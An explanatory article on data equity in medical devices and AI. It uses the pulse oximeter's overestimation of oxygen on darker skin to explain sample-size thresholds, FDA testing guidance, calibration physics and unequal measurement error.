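# Data equity in medical AI and devices: gaps in subgroup data and unfair care

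## What data equity means and where a medical tool can go wrong

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually for the fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying. It shines red and near-infrared light through the skin. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions depending on whether it is holding oxygen, and the device converts that difference into a percentage. The method is cheap, fast and painless, and emergency departments, operating rooms and intensive care units depend on it. However, it is well known that the device tends to overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, and researchers are still finding situations where this affects care. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, November 2026) reported on a study from Mass General Brigham,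 a Boston hospital group, in which scoring based on oxygen readings picked up roughly 20% fewer airflow-defined breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. This could make Black patients' sleep apnea look milder than it is.

The oximeter has become a textbook case in work on data equity, the aim of collecting, measuring and using data in ways that serve all groups fairly. In *Data (in)equities in data science*, Rountree, Parikh and Mukherjee (2026) call representativeness "the most upstream data equity concern", because without enough information on each subgroup nobody can detect the inequities that arise later. A subgroup is a part of the patient population with a trait in common, such as skin tone, sex, age or race. Upstream means earlier, and downstream later, in the chain that runs from data collection through measurement and treatment to a patient's health. If testers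 try a device on hardly anyone with dark skin, they cannot learn that it misreads dark skin, and the error goes on harming patients without appearing in anybody's results.

This is a claim about detection. People often pair it with the claim that nobody can repair early gaps in data afterwards, but the two claims need different evidence.

### Where the term comes from

Public health researchers were asking for better data on neglected groups before "data equity" was an established term. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, cite a 2002 paper on the lack of detailed data about asbestos risks among workers and a 2015 call for representative health data on minority groups. They date the explicit use of the term in computer science to the COVID-19 pandemic.

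The paper they credit is by Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe (2021), in *COVID-19 Brings Data Equity Challenges to the Fore*, which grew in part out of a workshop that the pandemic had pushed online in March 2020. Their worry was that governments were making urgent decisions with data that somebody else had gathered for some other purpose, such as billing insurers. They sorted the resulting problems into four facets:

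- Representation equity concerns groups that are missing or scarce in the record. A confirmed COVID-19 case requires a test, so where tests were hard to get, or people were wary of them, the case count fell short.
- Feature equity concerns missing attributes. For a time Louisiana was the only US state to release demographic information with its case data, and anyone studying racial disparities elsewhere had to extrapolate or guess.
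- Access equity concerns who can see and use the data.
- Outcome equity concerns what happens to people once a system is running. A contact-tracing app, for instance, can expose someone who tests positive to stigma or harassment.

If a dataset is a table with one row per person, representation is roughly about missing rows and feature equity about missing columns. An oximeter study with few dark-skinned patients lacks rows. One with many Black patients may still lack a column for skin pigmentation, because hospitals rarely measure it and researchers use race instead. Rountree and colleagues point out that two people of the same race can have very different skin tones.

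Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe argue in *The Many Facets of Data Equity* that equity involves more than any constraint a programmer can write into an algorithm. Two of their examples come from Boston. The city's app for reporting potholes would have under-reported those in poor neighbourhoods, where fewer people owned smartphones, so the city sent its own crews to use the app there. Better data solved that problem, but families rejected a later plan to optimize bus routes because it upset their schedules, even though it improved both efficiency and equity on paper.

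The World Economic Forum then gave the term a wider, more political meaning. Its *Defining Data Equity* (2024) defines data equity as a "shared responsibility for fair data practices" that promote human rights, opportunity and dignity, and includes a fair share of the benefits for those who contribute data. A longer white paper, *Advancing Data Equity* (2024), acknowledges that the term has no clear, widely accepted definition. It offers ten characteristics for organizations to consider, including sensitivity, trust and expertise, and bases them on a Māori model for deciding when to share knowledge. These characteristics are prompts for discussion and are hard to use as a test of a medical device.

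The earlier document says that equity problems neglected at the start "cannot simply be remedied at a later stage". The white paper repeats this in one passage, but in another warns only that such problems might not be easy to remedy later. The milder version is easier to defend, because Boston's pothole crews later made up for a gap left by the app's design.

Wang and colleagues assembled the most usable list for medicine, which has ten core concepts, half from computer science and half from public health. Their preprint dates from August 2025, and the journal version appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* in January 2026 (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

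| Concept | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Computer science | Equal treatment whatever a person's race, sex or other protected attribute |
| Accountability | Computer science | Measures that hold the makers and users of a system responsible for its results |
| Transparency | Computer science | How clearly the people concerned can see how an algorithm reaches its output |
| Ethics | Computer science | Principles of right conduct, and reasoning about them when they clash |
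| Privacy and confidentiality | Computer science | People's protections over their own information, and the duty of those who hold it not to disclose it |
| Selection bias | Public health | Systematic error that comes from who enters a study and who does not |
| Representativeness | Public health | How far a study sample reflects the diversity and needs of the target population |
| Generalizability | Public health | How far findings hold across other populations and settings |
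| Causality | Public health | Whether a link between exposure and outcome is cause and effect, after removing the influence of other factors |
| Information bias | Public health | Distortion from inaccurate measurement of key variables |

The list is not ranked by importance. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out formal mathematical definitions because the right ones depend on the problem. Rountree, Parikh and Mukherjee, who also worked on the list, supply such definitions for one problem, the oximeter, and in doing so put several of the concepts in sequence.

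### From the sample to the patient

The sequence needs two numbers for each patient. One is the true oxygen saturation of the arterial blood, the percentage of hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, which a laboratory measures from a blood sample drawn from an artery. Rountree and colleagues write it as W. The other is the oximeter's estimate, W*. The two are related by

W* = W + ε

where ε is the error. In their model skin pigmentation has no effect on W at all; it enters only through ε. Hypoxemia is dangerously low blood oxygen, which they set at a true saturation below 88%. When the true value is below 88% and the oximeter shows 92% or more, the patient has occult hypoxemia: the danger is real and the display looks acceptable. Since arterial sampling is slower and more invasive, clinicians often act on W* alone.

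Representation is the stage at which researchers and manufacturers choose whose data to collect, or leave it to circumstance. It fails when a dataset has too little information on a subgroup to answer the question at hand. Even a sample that matches the population exactly can include too few members of a small group. Often, though, the sample is also far from matching the population. Wang and colleagues counted the participants up to April 2025 in genome-wide association studies, which search for links between genes and disease. People of European ancestry made up 87.0% of participants but about 9.0% of the world's population. People of African ancestry made up 1.1% of participants and 15.5% of the world's population.

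Measurement is the stage at which a device or record turns a patient's condition into a value. The failure that matters for equity at this stage is differential measurement error, which is error that differs between groups. With this kind of error, the same oximeter reading can stand for different amounts of oxygen in patients from different groups. If an oximeter instead read two points too high for everyone, clinicians could correct for it by subtracting two.

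At the treatment stage, clinicians act on the recorded value. Under the simplest rule, they give supplemental oxygen when the reading drops below a cutoff, commonly between 88% and 94%. This stage fails when patients with the same need get different care. Staff may follow the rule but withhold oxygen from a patient who needs it because the reading is falsely high, or they may treat two patients with identical readings differently, for example because of racial stereotypes. Both failures affect the health outcome, which Rountree and colleagues illustrate with time in intensive care or the need for a mechanical ventilator.

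Their causal diagram, which traces how skin pigmentation comes to affect a patient's outcome, leaves out sampling. That makes sense because the choice of volunteers for an earlier study doesn't directly affect a current patient's blood. Sampling affects patients indirectly, through how devices are built and evaluated. A manufacturer that calibrates its device on light-skinned volunteers may build in the error, and an evaluator with few dark-skinned patients may then fail to notice it. The argument that representation comes first rests mainly on the evaluator's difficulty in detecting the error.

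The evaluator's chance of noticing depends on statistical power, the probability that a study finds a real difference. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference of the expected size. Power rises with the size of the difference and the number of patients, and falls when readings vary widely. When a study compares two groups, the smaller one usually limits its power. If a study had paired oximeter and blood readings from 990 light-skinned patients and 10 dark-skinned ones, adding another thousand light-skinned patients would barely sharpen the comparison, because the average error in the group of ten would be as uncertain as before. Finding no difference between the groups in such a study would not show that the device works equally well for both. Rountree and colleagues use this reasoning to set a minimum amount of information that a study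 needs on each group.

The model is, by their own description, highly stylized. It divides skin tone into dark and light and leaves out other illnesses and circumstances that might affect both the reading and the care.

### Algorithms that learn from patient records

A clinical algorithm goes through the same stages, with records in place of volunteers. To train a model, developers start with the records of past patients. Each record contains inputs, such as age, laboratory results and oxygen readings, and a label, which is what the model is meant to predict, such as whether the patient later needed a ventilator. During training, software repeatedly makes a prediction for each record, compares it with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The developers then test the model on records they kept out of training. In use, the model produces a score for a new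 patient, and a clinician or a hospital rule turns the score into a decision. An AI-enabled device is a medical device whose software relies on this kind of model.

If a subgroup has few records in the training data, mistakes on its members add little to the total error that training reduces, so the model may fit them poorly. Testing may not reveal this, since developers usually take the test records from the same pool, where the subgroup is also small. A model can therefore have a high average score and still predict badly for a small group. Detecting this requires a separate analysis of each group, with enough patients in each.

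More records do not help if the values in them are wrong. Oximeter readings go into hospital databases, and Wang and colleagues warn that the device's errors become errors in health data about whole populations. A label can also be a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one of interest. The World Economic Forum describes commercial algorithms for selecting patients for complex care that predicted healthcare costs instead of severity of illness. The algorithms put Black patients at a disadvantage because the health system had historically spent less on their treatment. The problem was the choice of label, and adding more Black patients to the training data would not by itself have changed what the algorithms learned to predict.

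### Health equity and algorithmic fairness

Data equity overlaps with the older idea of health equity, which Wang and colleagues describe as the pursuit of the best possible health for everyone, regardless of demographics, income or geography. Good data are one of many means to that goal. An oximeter that read every skin tone perfectly would not help a patient who could not reach a hospital. The extent to which better data narrow gaps in health is less settled than enthusiasm for the term suggests. *The role of data in public health and health innovation* (Yelpaala, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) still lists the connection between the two among the subjects that need research and conceptual frameworks.

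Algorithmic fairness is narrower than data equity. It concerns whether a model's predictions or decisions treat groups or individuals impartially, and researchers have proposed many formal tests for it. Demographic parity requires that a model flag the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires that groups have the same rate of correct flags among people with the condition and the same rate of mistaken flags among people without it. Equality of opportunity, the test that Rountree and colleagues apply to the oximeter, requires that patients who need an intervention be equally likely to get it, whatever their group. These tests can conflict. If hypoxemia were twice as common in one group as in another, a perfect detector would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity, because it would flag twice the share of that group.

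A fairness test can also mislead if the values it uses are inaccurate. Suppose an auditor checks a hospital's records and finds that Black and white patients with the same oximeter reading received oxygen equally often. The hospital is treating both groups alike according to the recorded data, but it may be failing equality of opportunity when judged by true saturation, because more of the Black patients who needed oxygen had readings above the cutoff.

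Wang and colleagues call data equity "an essential first step" that does not automatically guarantee fair learning or fair decisions. Prediction equity means equally good predictions for each group, and decision equity means equally good decisions. A hospital could give one group less oxygen than another at the same level of risk, even if the model predicted equally well for both. A model that predicted worse for one group could still do that group little harm if staff knew about the weakness and drew arterial blood whenever a reading came near the cutoff.

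## Representation, or how much data on a group is enough

The participation-to-prevalence ratio is a group's share of the study sample divided by its share of the target population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match, and a ratio of 0.5 means the group's share of the study is half its share of the population. Rountree and colleagues treat having enough information on the group as the fundamental requirement, and the ratio does not show whether a study meets it.

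A sample that matches the population can include too few people from a small group to show reliably whether a device works differently for them. Suppose an evaluator tests an oximeter on 200 people, 26 of whom (13%) have dark skin, and the ratio of their share of the sample to their share of the population is 1. With a fairly ordinary amount of scatter in the readings, the study has only about a 35% chance of detecting a one-point difference in average error between the groups. Recruiting 100 people from each group would raise that chance to about 65%, but it would also raise the ratio for dark-skinned people to 3.8, which looks like a badly skewed sample.

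A low ratio doesn't prove that a group has too little data, either. In the genome studies that Wang and colleagues counted, people of African ancestry had a ratio of about 0.07. Whether that means too little data depends on the question and the size of the whole dataset. If a million people took part, the group's 1.1% share would be 11,000 people, which is plenty for studying a common gene variant with a large effect but perhaps far too few for a rare one.

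Rountree and colleagues call a match with the population a common necessary condition for representativeness, but they also recommend oversampling small groups, which breaks the match. The match matters when researchers want a single figure for the whole population. Suppose an oximeter reads 3 points too high on dark skin and 1 point too high on light skin. A sample split evenly between the groups gives an average error of 2 points, while the true average in a population with 13% dark-skinned people is about 1.3. Researchers who know each group's share of the population can correct this by weighting the results. However, weighting can't make up for having too few people in one group, because it adds no new readings.

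The match that Rountree and colleagues define also compares the whole combination of traits, including age, circulation and illness, not just group shares. A study could therefore recruit the right number of dark-skinned people and still fail to match because all of them were young and healthy.

Early oximeter research had few dark-skinned participants. As Rountree and colleagues recount, Jubran and Tobin pointed out in 1990 that the data for calibrating oximeters came mainly from white people, and in 2022 they wrote that the field had largely ignored their point. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns, Sorrell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eight laboratory studies published between 1976 and 2023, with 438 healthy volunteers in total. Only three evaluated skin tone, and the earlier studies had a particularly low share of participants with darker skin or from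 non-white groups.

### Deriving the threshold

Rountree and colleagues quantify "enough information." The oximeter's average error is μ₁ in people with dark skin and μ₀ in people with light skin. The evaluator wants to know the difference, μ₁ − μ₀, but can only estimate it from n₁ dark-skinned and n₀ light-skinned participants.

Individual errors scatter around each group's average with a standard deviation of σ. If each reading comes from a different person, the average of n readings has a variance of σ²/n, so it becomes steadier as n grows. The groups consist of different people, so the two variances add:

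variance of the estimated difference = σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. In the example, if σ is 3 points in both groups, the 26 dark-skinned people contribute 0.35 to the variance and the 174 light-skinned people contribute 0.05.

Turned upside down, a group's variance becomes n/σ², which statisticians call the Fisher information about its average.

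Next, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when an estimated difference is real. The conventional rule is to report one when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is zero, chance alone will produce such an estimate 5% of the time. Now suppose the true difference is δ. Estimates from repeated studies would scatter around δ, and 80% of them would land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For the study to have 80% power, that point can't be lower than the 1.96 cutoff, so δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the detection threshold, the least information that will do:

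I* = (z for significance + z for power)² / δ² = (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

For a difference of one percentage point, I* is 7.8.

An evaluator who wants to detect a difference of half a point instead of one needs four times as much information, because the formula squares δ. Rountree and colleagues define δ as the smallest difference in error that would lead to a consequential difference in treatment, so someone has to make a clinical judgement before doing any statistics.

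### Testing it on two groups

Rountree and colleagues apply the threshold to each group separately. They describe an n/σ² of at least I* in every group as sufficient, but it is not sufficient for comparing two groups. If both groups just meet the threshold, each average has a variance of 1/I*, and the difference between them has a variance of 2/I*, twice what the derivation allows. A true difference of δ is then only 1.98 standard errors from zero, just above the cutoff of 1.96, so the power is about 51%.

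The exact condition puts the limit on the sum:

σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀ ≤ 1/I*

The published condition is still necessary, because neither term can use up the whole allowance and so each group must exceed I*. Requiring twice I* in each group would always be sufficient. The published version would instead be right for testing whether one group's average error differs from a fixed value such as zero.

The slip is harmless in the paper. In the simulated dataset with both sources of bias, the information is 81.4 for Black patients and 653.3 for white patients, which together give about nine times the information the comparison needs. The slip would matter to someone using the formula to plan the smallest acceptable study.

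A finger-clip oximeter at the accuracy limit recommended by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, has a scatter of roughly σ = 3 points. With that scatter and δ = 1 point, the published rule gives 71 people per group. The exact condition gives about 283 people in total if the groups are equal in size, or about 141 in each. If dark-skinned people make up 13% of the sample, the total rises to about 625, of whom 81 have dark skin.

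| Smaller group's share of the sample | People needed in total | Of whom in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 283 | 141 |
| 25% | 377 | 94 |
| 13% | 625 | 81 |
| 5% | 1,487 | 74 |
| 2% | 3,604 | 72 |

Arguments for oversampling usually omit a drawback. The equal design needs fewer people overall but 60 more from the smaller group. When each participant needs a tube in an artery, as in oximeter tests, every extra person adds expense and discomfort, so the smaller total makes oversampling clearly better. When researchers are using hospital records and data on the larger group are nearly free, they may do just as well by using all the data they have, provided the smaller group is big enough.

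Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, recruited 903 patients from 24 intensive care units in England and oversampled people with darker skin. Their simulations had shown that 900 patients would give at least 90% power to detect a 1.5-point difference in average error between an intermediate and a dark skin tone. Among patients with a recorded ethnic group, 31% were white and 24% Black, proportions very different from those of the British population but suited to a comparison across skin tones. Even so, only 95 of the 5,656 arterial measurements were below 88%, so the study's estimates of occult hypoxemia were imprecise. Questions about treatment and outcomes generally need even larger samples.

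### People and readings

The calculation so far assumes one reading per person, but oximeter studies usually take twenty or more. Readings from the same finger tend to err in the same direction, and FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, warns that this correlation makes the results less certain than the number of readings suggests. If a group has k people with m readings each, then

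variance of the group's average = (variance between people)/k + (variance within a person)/(k × m)

Taking more readings from the same people reduces only the error that comes from variation within each person. Suppose the total variance is 9, as before, and half of it comes from differences between people. Two hundred readings from ten people then give about as much information as 19 readings from 19 different people. Taking a thousand readings from each of the ten would raise that figure only to 20.

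The FDA's 2013 guidance for oximeter manufacturers recommended testing at least ten people and taking at least 200 readings in a controlled desaturation study. In these studies, healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, so that their saturation falls in steps to about 70%, while staff compare arterial blood samples with simultaneous oximeter readings. The guidance recommended that at least two participants, or 15% if that was more, be "darkly pigmented". On the assumptions above, a panel of two dark-skinned and eight light-skinned people would have about a 9% chance of detecting a one-point difference between the groups, compared with a 5% chance of a positive result if there were no difference. It would miss a two-point difference about four times in five.

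The main accuracy measure also hid differences between groups, because it pooled everyone's readings. This measure, the root mean square error, is the square root of the average squared error, and for most sensors it had to be under 3 points. An oximeter could be right on average for light skin and read 3 points too high on average for dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in each group. Its root mean square error would be 2.5 points for light skin and 3.9 for dark skin. In a panel where two of ten people had dark skin, the pooled error would be 2.8 points, and the device would pass.

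### When race matches and skin tone does not

The 2013 guidance had another weakness that a larger panel would not have fixed. According to the FDA briefing, the agency based the 15% on census figures for race, not on the distribution of skin tones in the population. Because race is only loosely related to skin tone, a study can match the population on race and still include hardly anyone with very dark skin.

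Consider a study of 1,000 people, with one reading each, in which 130 participants are Black, in line with the population. Only 13 of them have very dark skin. Suppose the oximeter reads 2 points higher for those 13 than for everyone else. The sample passes both tests of representation, because the participation-to-prevalence ratio for Black participants is 1 and the sample is large enough to detect a one-point difference between Black and other participants. But averaged over all 130 Black participants, the error is only 0.2 points, and with σ still at 3 points the study has about an 11% chance of detecting it. If the researchers had measured skin tone and compared the 13 with the rest, they would have had about a 67% chance of detecting the 2-point error, and 18 such people would have been enough for 80% power.

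The first remedy in this case is to record each participant's measured skin tone, and the second is to add a few more participants. Recruiting another 130 Black participants with the same mix of skin tones would help much less without those measurements, because the average error would still be 0.2 points.

Judging skin tone by eye is only a partial solution. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus, Law and colleagues, 2024) tested 34 healthy people and classified their skin with both a common visual scale and an instrument that measures reflected light. The visual scale frequently put people in the dark category when the instrument did not. A manufacturer relying on such a scale could appear to meet its quota of dark-skinned participants while enrolling far fewer. Most manufacturers had no standard scale, and most of the studies they sent to the FDA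 after 2013 sorted people only as light or dark, or as light, medium or dark.

### The FDA's new draft

In January 2025, the FDA proposed a much larger test in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It had presented a smaller version to its advisers in February 2024.

| | 2013 guidance | 2024 proposal | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 or more | 24 or more | 150 or more |
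| Paired readings | 200 or more | 480 | 3,000 or more |
| Participants with dark skin | 2 people or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% | At least 25% |
| Skin tone assessment | No standard scale | Color chart and instrument | Color chart and instrument |
| Limit on differences between skin tones | None | 1.5 or 3.5 points, depending on saturation | The same, with statistical confidence |

The color chart is the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades. Staff compare it with each participant's forehead and place the person in a light, medium or dark group. Each group must contain at least a quarter of the participants. The instrument gives the individual typology angle, which is calculated from the lightness and yellowness of the skin and runs from above 80° for very light skin to below −80° for very dark skin. At least half of the dark group should measure −50° or lower. The draft states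 that the chart is not a proxy for race or ethnicity, which manufacturers should record separately.

To pass, a device needs a root mean square error below 3 points. The difference in average error between skin tones must also be less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The manufacturer must show this with 95% confidence, so the whole range of plausible values must lie within the limit.

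That last requirement in the draft gives the manufacturer a reason to recruit enough people from each group, because a small study leaves a wide range of plausible values and the device fails. If a device instead passed unless somebody found a difference, a small study would help the manufacturer, because it would probably find none.

### Thirty-four oximeters

In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, Hughes, Chen, Law and colleagues (2025) tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults. They used groups of at least 24 people, at least a quarter of them with dark skin, as regulators had suggested when the study was designed. They then simulated the results with different selections of participants and found that 18 of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on whose readings were included.

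The number of devices that passed depended as much on the rule applied as on the people tested. With 24 participants, 22 devices met the FDA's 2013 accuracy limit and 28 met the looser 2017 limit of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the global standard for oximeters. Twenty-one met the criteria the researchers expected in the next ISO standard, but only one met those they expected from the FDA. More devices passed when the groups were larger, as one would expect if some failures were due to uncertainty rather than the devices themselves.

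Eleven of 34 oximeters overestimated oxygen more in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. The median gap was 1.42 points, according to *We have been auditing the wrong layer* in the critical care newsletter ICCN (2026). The other 23 oximeters did not show this pattern, although some may have had a gap too small to detect with groups of this size.

When pass-or-fail results are this unstable, a manufacturer that runs its own tests could pass by choosing participants carefully or by dropping those with unfavorable results afterwards. The FDA draft addresses both by recommending that manufacturers enroll eligible volunteers consecutively and keep everyone they enroll in the analysis, including people with incomplete readings.

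### Criticisms of the draft

The most detailed critique, reported in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, comes from Michael Lipnick, who works at a hypoxia research laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues. They consider the draft a significant improvement but object to a fixed sample of 150 participants, because there is no agreement on the best sample size and it differs from one device to another. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could run such large studies soon, which could shrink the market, raise prices and leave some patients without an oximeter. They would prefer an adaptive design, in which the manufacturer adjusts the number of participants as results come in. The draft allows this but has little detail on how small such a study could be.

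One sample size can't suit every oximeter. Suppose a study compares 38 people with dark skin, the fewest the draft permits, with 38 people with light skin, taking 20 readings from each person. Suppose also that the true gap between the groups is half a point, well within the 1.5-point limit. If the readings have a standard deviation of 3 points, with half of the variance between people, the device would pass only about half the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would pass about 85% of the time. An adaptive design would therefore save money for makers of precise oximeters, but makers of noisy ones might need more than 150 people.

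The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said many of the recommendations lacked a scientific or statistical rationale and asked the FDA to withdraw the draft and work on the ISO standard instead, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The existing ISO standard is a weak alternative. Martin and colleagues note that it requires observations from only ten people and does not specify their skin tone, though it is being revised.

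Martin and colleagues think the FDA's limits may be too loose. The home oximeters they tested differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points between light and dark skin, so most would count as having no disparity under the 1.5-point limit, even though they missed low oxygen considerably more often in darker-skinned patients. Lipnick and colleagues add that the limits rest largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. If the limit is wrong, a larger sample will only show with more confidence whether a device meets the wrong limit.

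The draft's definition of dark skin also has a gap. Only half of the dark group has to meet the instrument's cutoff, and the dark group can be as small as a quarter of the participants. Lipnick and colleagues calculate that a panel could satisfy the draft even if only 12.5% of its members, or 19 people out of 150, had objectively dark skin. With a standard deviation of 3 points split as before, 19 people provide about half the information that the threshold requires for a one-point difference. Setting instrument cutoffs for all three groups would be an easy fix, and Lipnick and colleagues say the new ISO standard is moving toward this.

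Recruiting more volunteers wouldn't resolve another objection, which concerns how they are tested. Manufacturers commonly warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and strengthens the sensor's signal. Some data suggest that this can mask differences between skin tones. The draft recommends that manufacturers report signal strength, but it doesn't ban warming. Hospital patients often have poor circulation, and the FDA's briefing describes extending results from healthy volunteers to the critically ill as a challenge. Results from 150 people with warm hands may therefore be of little use in predicting how a device will perform in intensive care, even if they include plenty of data on every skin tone.

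The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will not be legally binding. The agency published its priorities for fiscal 2027 on October 1, 2026, and put finalizing the document on its second-tier list (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It plans to publish the documents on that list if resources permit, and it took comments on its priorities until November 30. The 2013 guidance and its ten-person panel stay in place until the agency finalizes the draft.

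## Measurement, or when the same reading means different things

An oximeter estimates oxygen indirectly. It measures light and displays the oxygen percentage that was recorded with similar light measurements in a group of volunteers. The choice of volunteers therefore affects both the number displayed and the chance that anyone will notice if it is wrong.

### From light to a percentage

With each heartbeat a little more arterial blood enters the finger and a little less light gets through. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light too, but they absorb roughly the same amount throughout the beat. The device divides the change during each beat by the average amount of light, which in principle cancels whatever stays constant. It does this for both colors and takes the ratio, which Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse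 oximetry*, write as

R = (change in red ÷ average red) / (change in infrared ÷ average infrared)

Blood that carries less oxygen absorbs more red light, so R goes up as saturation goes down. A calibration equation then turns R into a percentage:

displayed saturation = C₁ − C₂ × R

The manufacturer finds the constants C₁ and C₂ in a desaturation study like those that test accuracy. Staff pair each value of R with an arterial blood sample, and the manufacturer fits the equation to the pairs. According to Benner and colleagues, usually about 85% of the volunteers have light skin.

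Benner and colleagues argue that melanin, the main pigment in skin, fails to cancel out as bone does because the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in oximeters emit a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometers wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly. The red light that passes through dark skin therefore has a longer average wavelength, at which oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb more similar amounts of light. This makes R too low, so the oximeter overestimates the blood's oxygen level.

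Suppose C₁ is 110 and C₂ is 25, and dark skin lowers R by 8%. At a true saturation of 97.5%, R should be 0.50 but is 0.46, and the device shows 98.5%. At a true saturation of 85%, R should be 1.00 but is 0.92, and the device shows 87%. The error doubles from one percentage point to two as the patient gets sicker.

Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, tested this explanation with a computer model of light passing through a finger. With LEDs, the correct calibration curve depended on the amount of melanin, and the error grew with more melanin and with less oxygen. With lasers, which they modeled as emitting a single wavelength, the dependence disappeared. Experiments on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* are consistent with this, since pigmented skin weakened the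 response of red light to changes in oxygen. However, the broad band of wavelengths from LEDs may not be the only cause. Blaney and Fantini discuss an earlier simulation that produced a skin-tone bias without it. Their own main example also used a 50-nanometer band, which is at the upper end of what real oximeters emit.

If one equation has to serve everybody, the mix of volunteers used to fit it determines whose readings are less accurate. For example, if the manufacturer fits the equation so that the average error across all volunteers is zero, the mix determines how the two-point gap at a true saturation of 85% is split between the groups.

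| Share of volunteers with dark skin | Error on dark skin | Error on light skin |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.7 points too high | 0.3 points too low |
| 50% | 1 point too high | 1 point too low |
| 100% | None | 2 points too low |

The gap is two points in every row. Benner and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that a different set of volunteers would only change which patients get inaccurate readings. A panel of mostly dark-skinned volunteers would produce more false alarms in light-skinned patients. False alarms are still errors, but they are arguably preferable to missed cases because they usually lead to another check, which a missed case may not.

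### Equal average error is not enough

Rountree and colleagues model measured saturation as true saturation plus an error that can depend on skin pigmentation, other clinical factors such as blood flow, and the true saturation. Differential measurement error can therefore occur even among patients with the same true saturation.

For measurement to be equitable, Rountree and colleagues require that the average error be the same in every group:

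E[ε | A] = c for every group A

The constant c doesn't have to be zero, since clinicians can allow for an error that everybody shares. This is a reasonable first check, but an oximeter can pass it and still miss far more hypoxemia in one group than in another.

This can happen when errors vary more in one group than in another. Suppose the average error is zero in both groups, but the standard deviation is 3 points in the first and 4 points in the second. A patient whose true saturation is 86% will get a reading of 92% or more only if the error is at least 6 points. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens 2.3% of the time in the first group and 6.7% of the time in the second.

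Real differences in spread are of about this size. Benner and colleagues took pooled estimates from a meta-analysis, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*. The average error was 1.16 points in Black patients and 0.44 in white patients, and the standard deviations were 4.48 and 3.80. If μ is the average error and σ the standard deviation, the probability that a patient with a given reading is truly below 88% is

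1 − Φ((reading − 88 − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a reading of 94%, this gives 14% for Black patients and 7% for white patients. If a correction brought the average error in Black patients down to 0.44 but left the spread alone, their figure would still be about 11%, so equalizing the averages would close only about half the gap.

The formula assumes that the errors are normally distributed and have the same average at every reading, which is not quite true. Even so, when Benner and colleagues applied it to all readings of 92% or higher, they predicted that occult hypoxemia would be 2.1 times as common in Black patients. The meta-analysis found a ratio of 1.84.

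In *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022) examined the spread in 218,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements from American intensive care units. The oximeter was off by more than 10 points in 8.1% of the pairs from Black patients and 4.9% of those from white patients. They then treated the oximeter as an alarm that goes off below a chosen reading and asked whether any choice of cutoffs would make it work equally well for both groups.

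| Group and cutoff | True hypoxemia detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| White patients, 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black patients, 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black patients, 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

A higher cutoff for Black patients nearly equalized detection rates but widened the gap in false alarm rates. For Asian patients, shifting the cutoff by one point brought both rates close to those of white patients, although there was only one-twentieth as much data.

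Two features of these data make the spread look larger than the sensor's own error. The two measurements in a pair could be up to ten minutes apart, long enough for a patient's oxygen level to change. Also, as Patwari and colleagues point out, "Black" covers a wide range of skin tones. If the average error depends on melanin, grouping many skin tones together makes the errors look more scattered than they are for any one tone. Part of the extra spread may therefore come from the race category rather than a noisier signal.

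An average can also hide an error that appears mainly at low oxygen. In the English intensive care study by Martin and colleagues, fewer than 2% of arterial measurements were below 88%. If an oximeter read 5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin at those saturations, and identically everywhere else, the gap in average error would be less than a tenth of a point. The study would need an enormous sample to detect that gap, even though the oximeter would be overstating oxygen levels in the dark-skinned patients whose low oxygen it is meant to detect.

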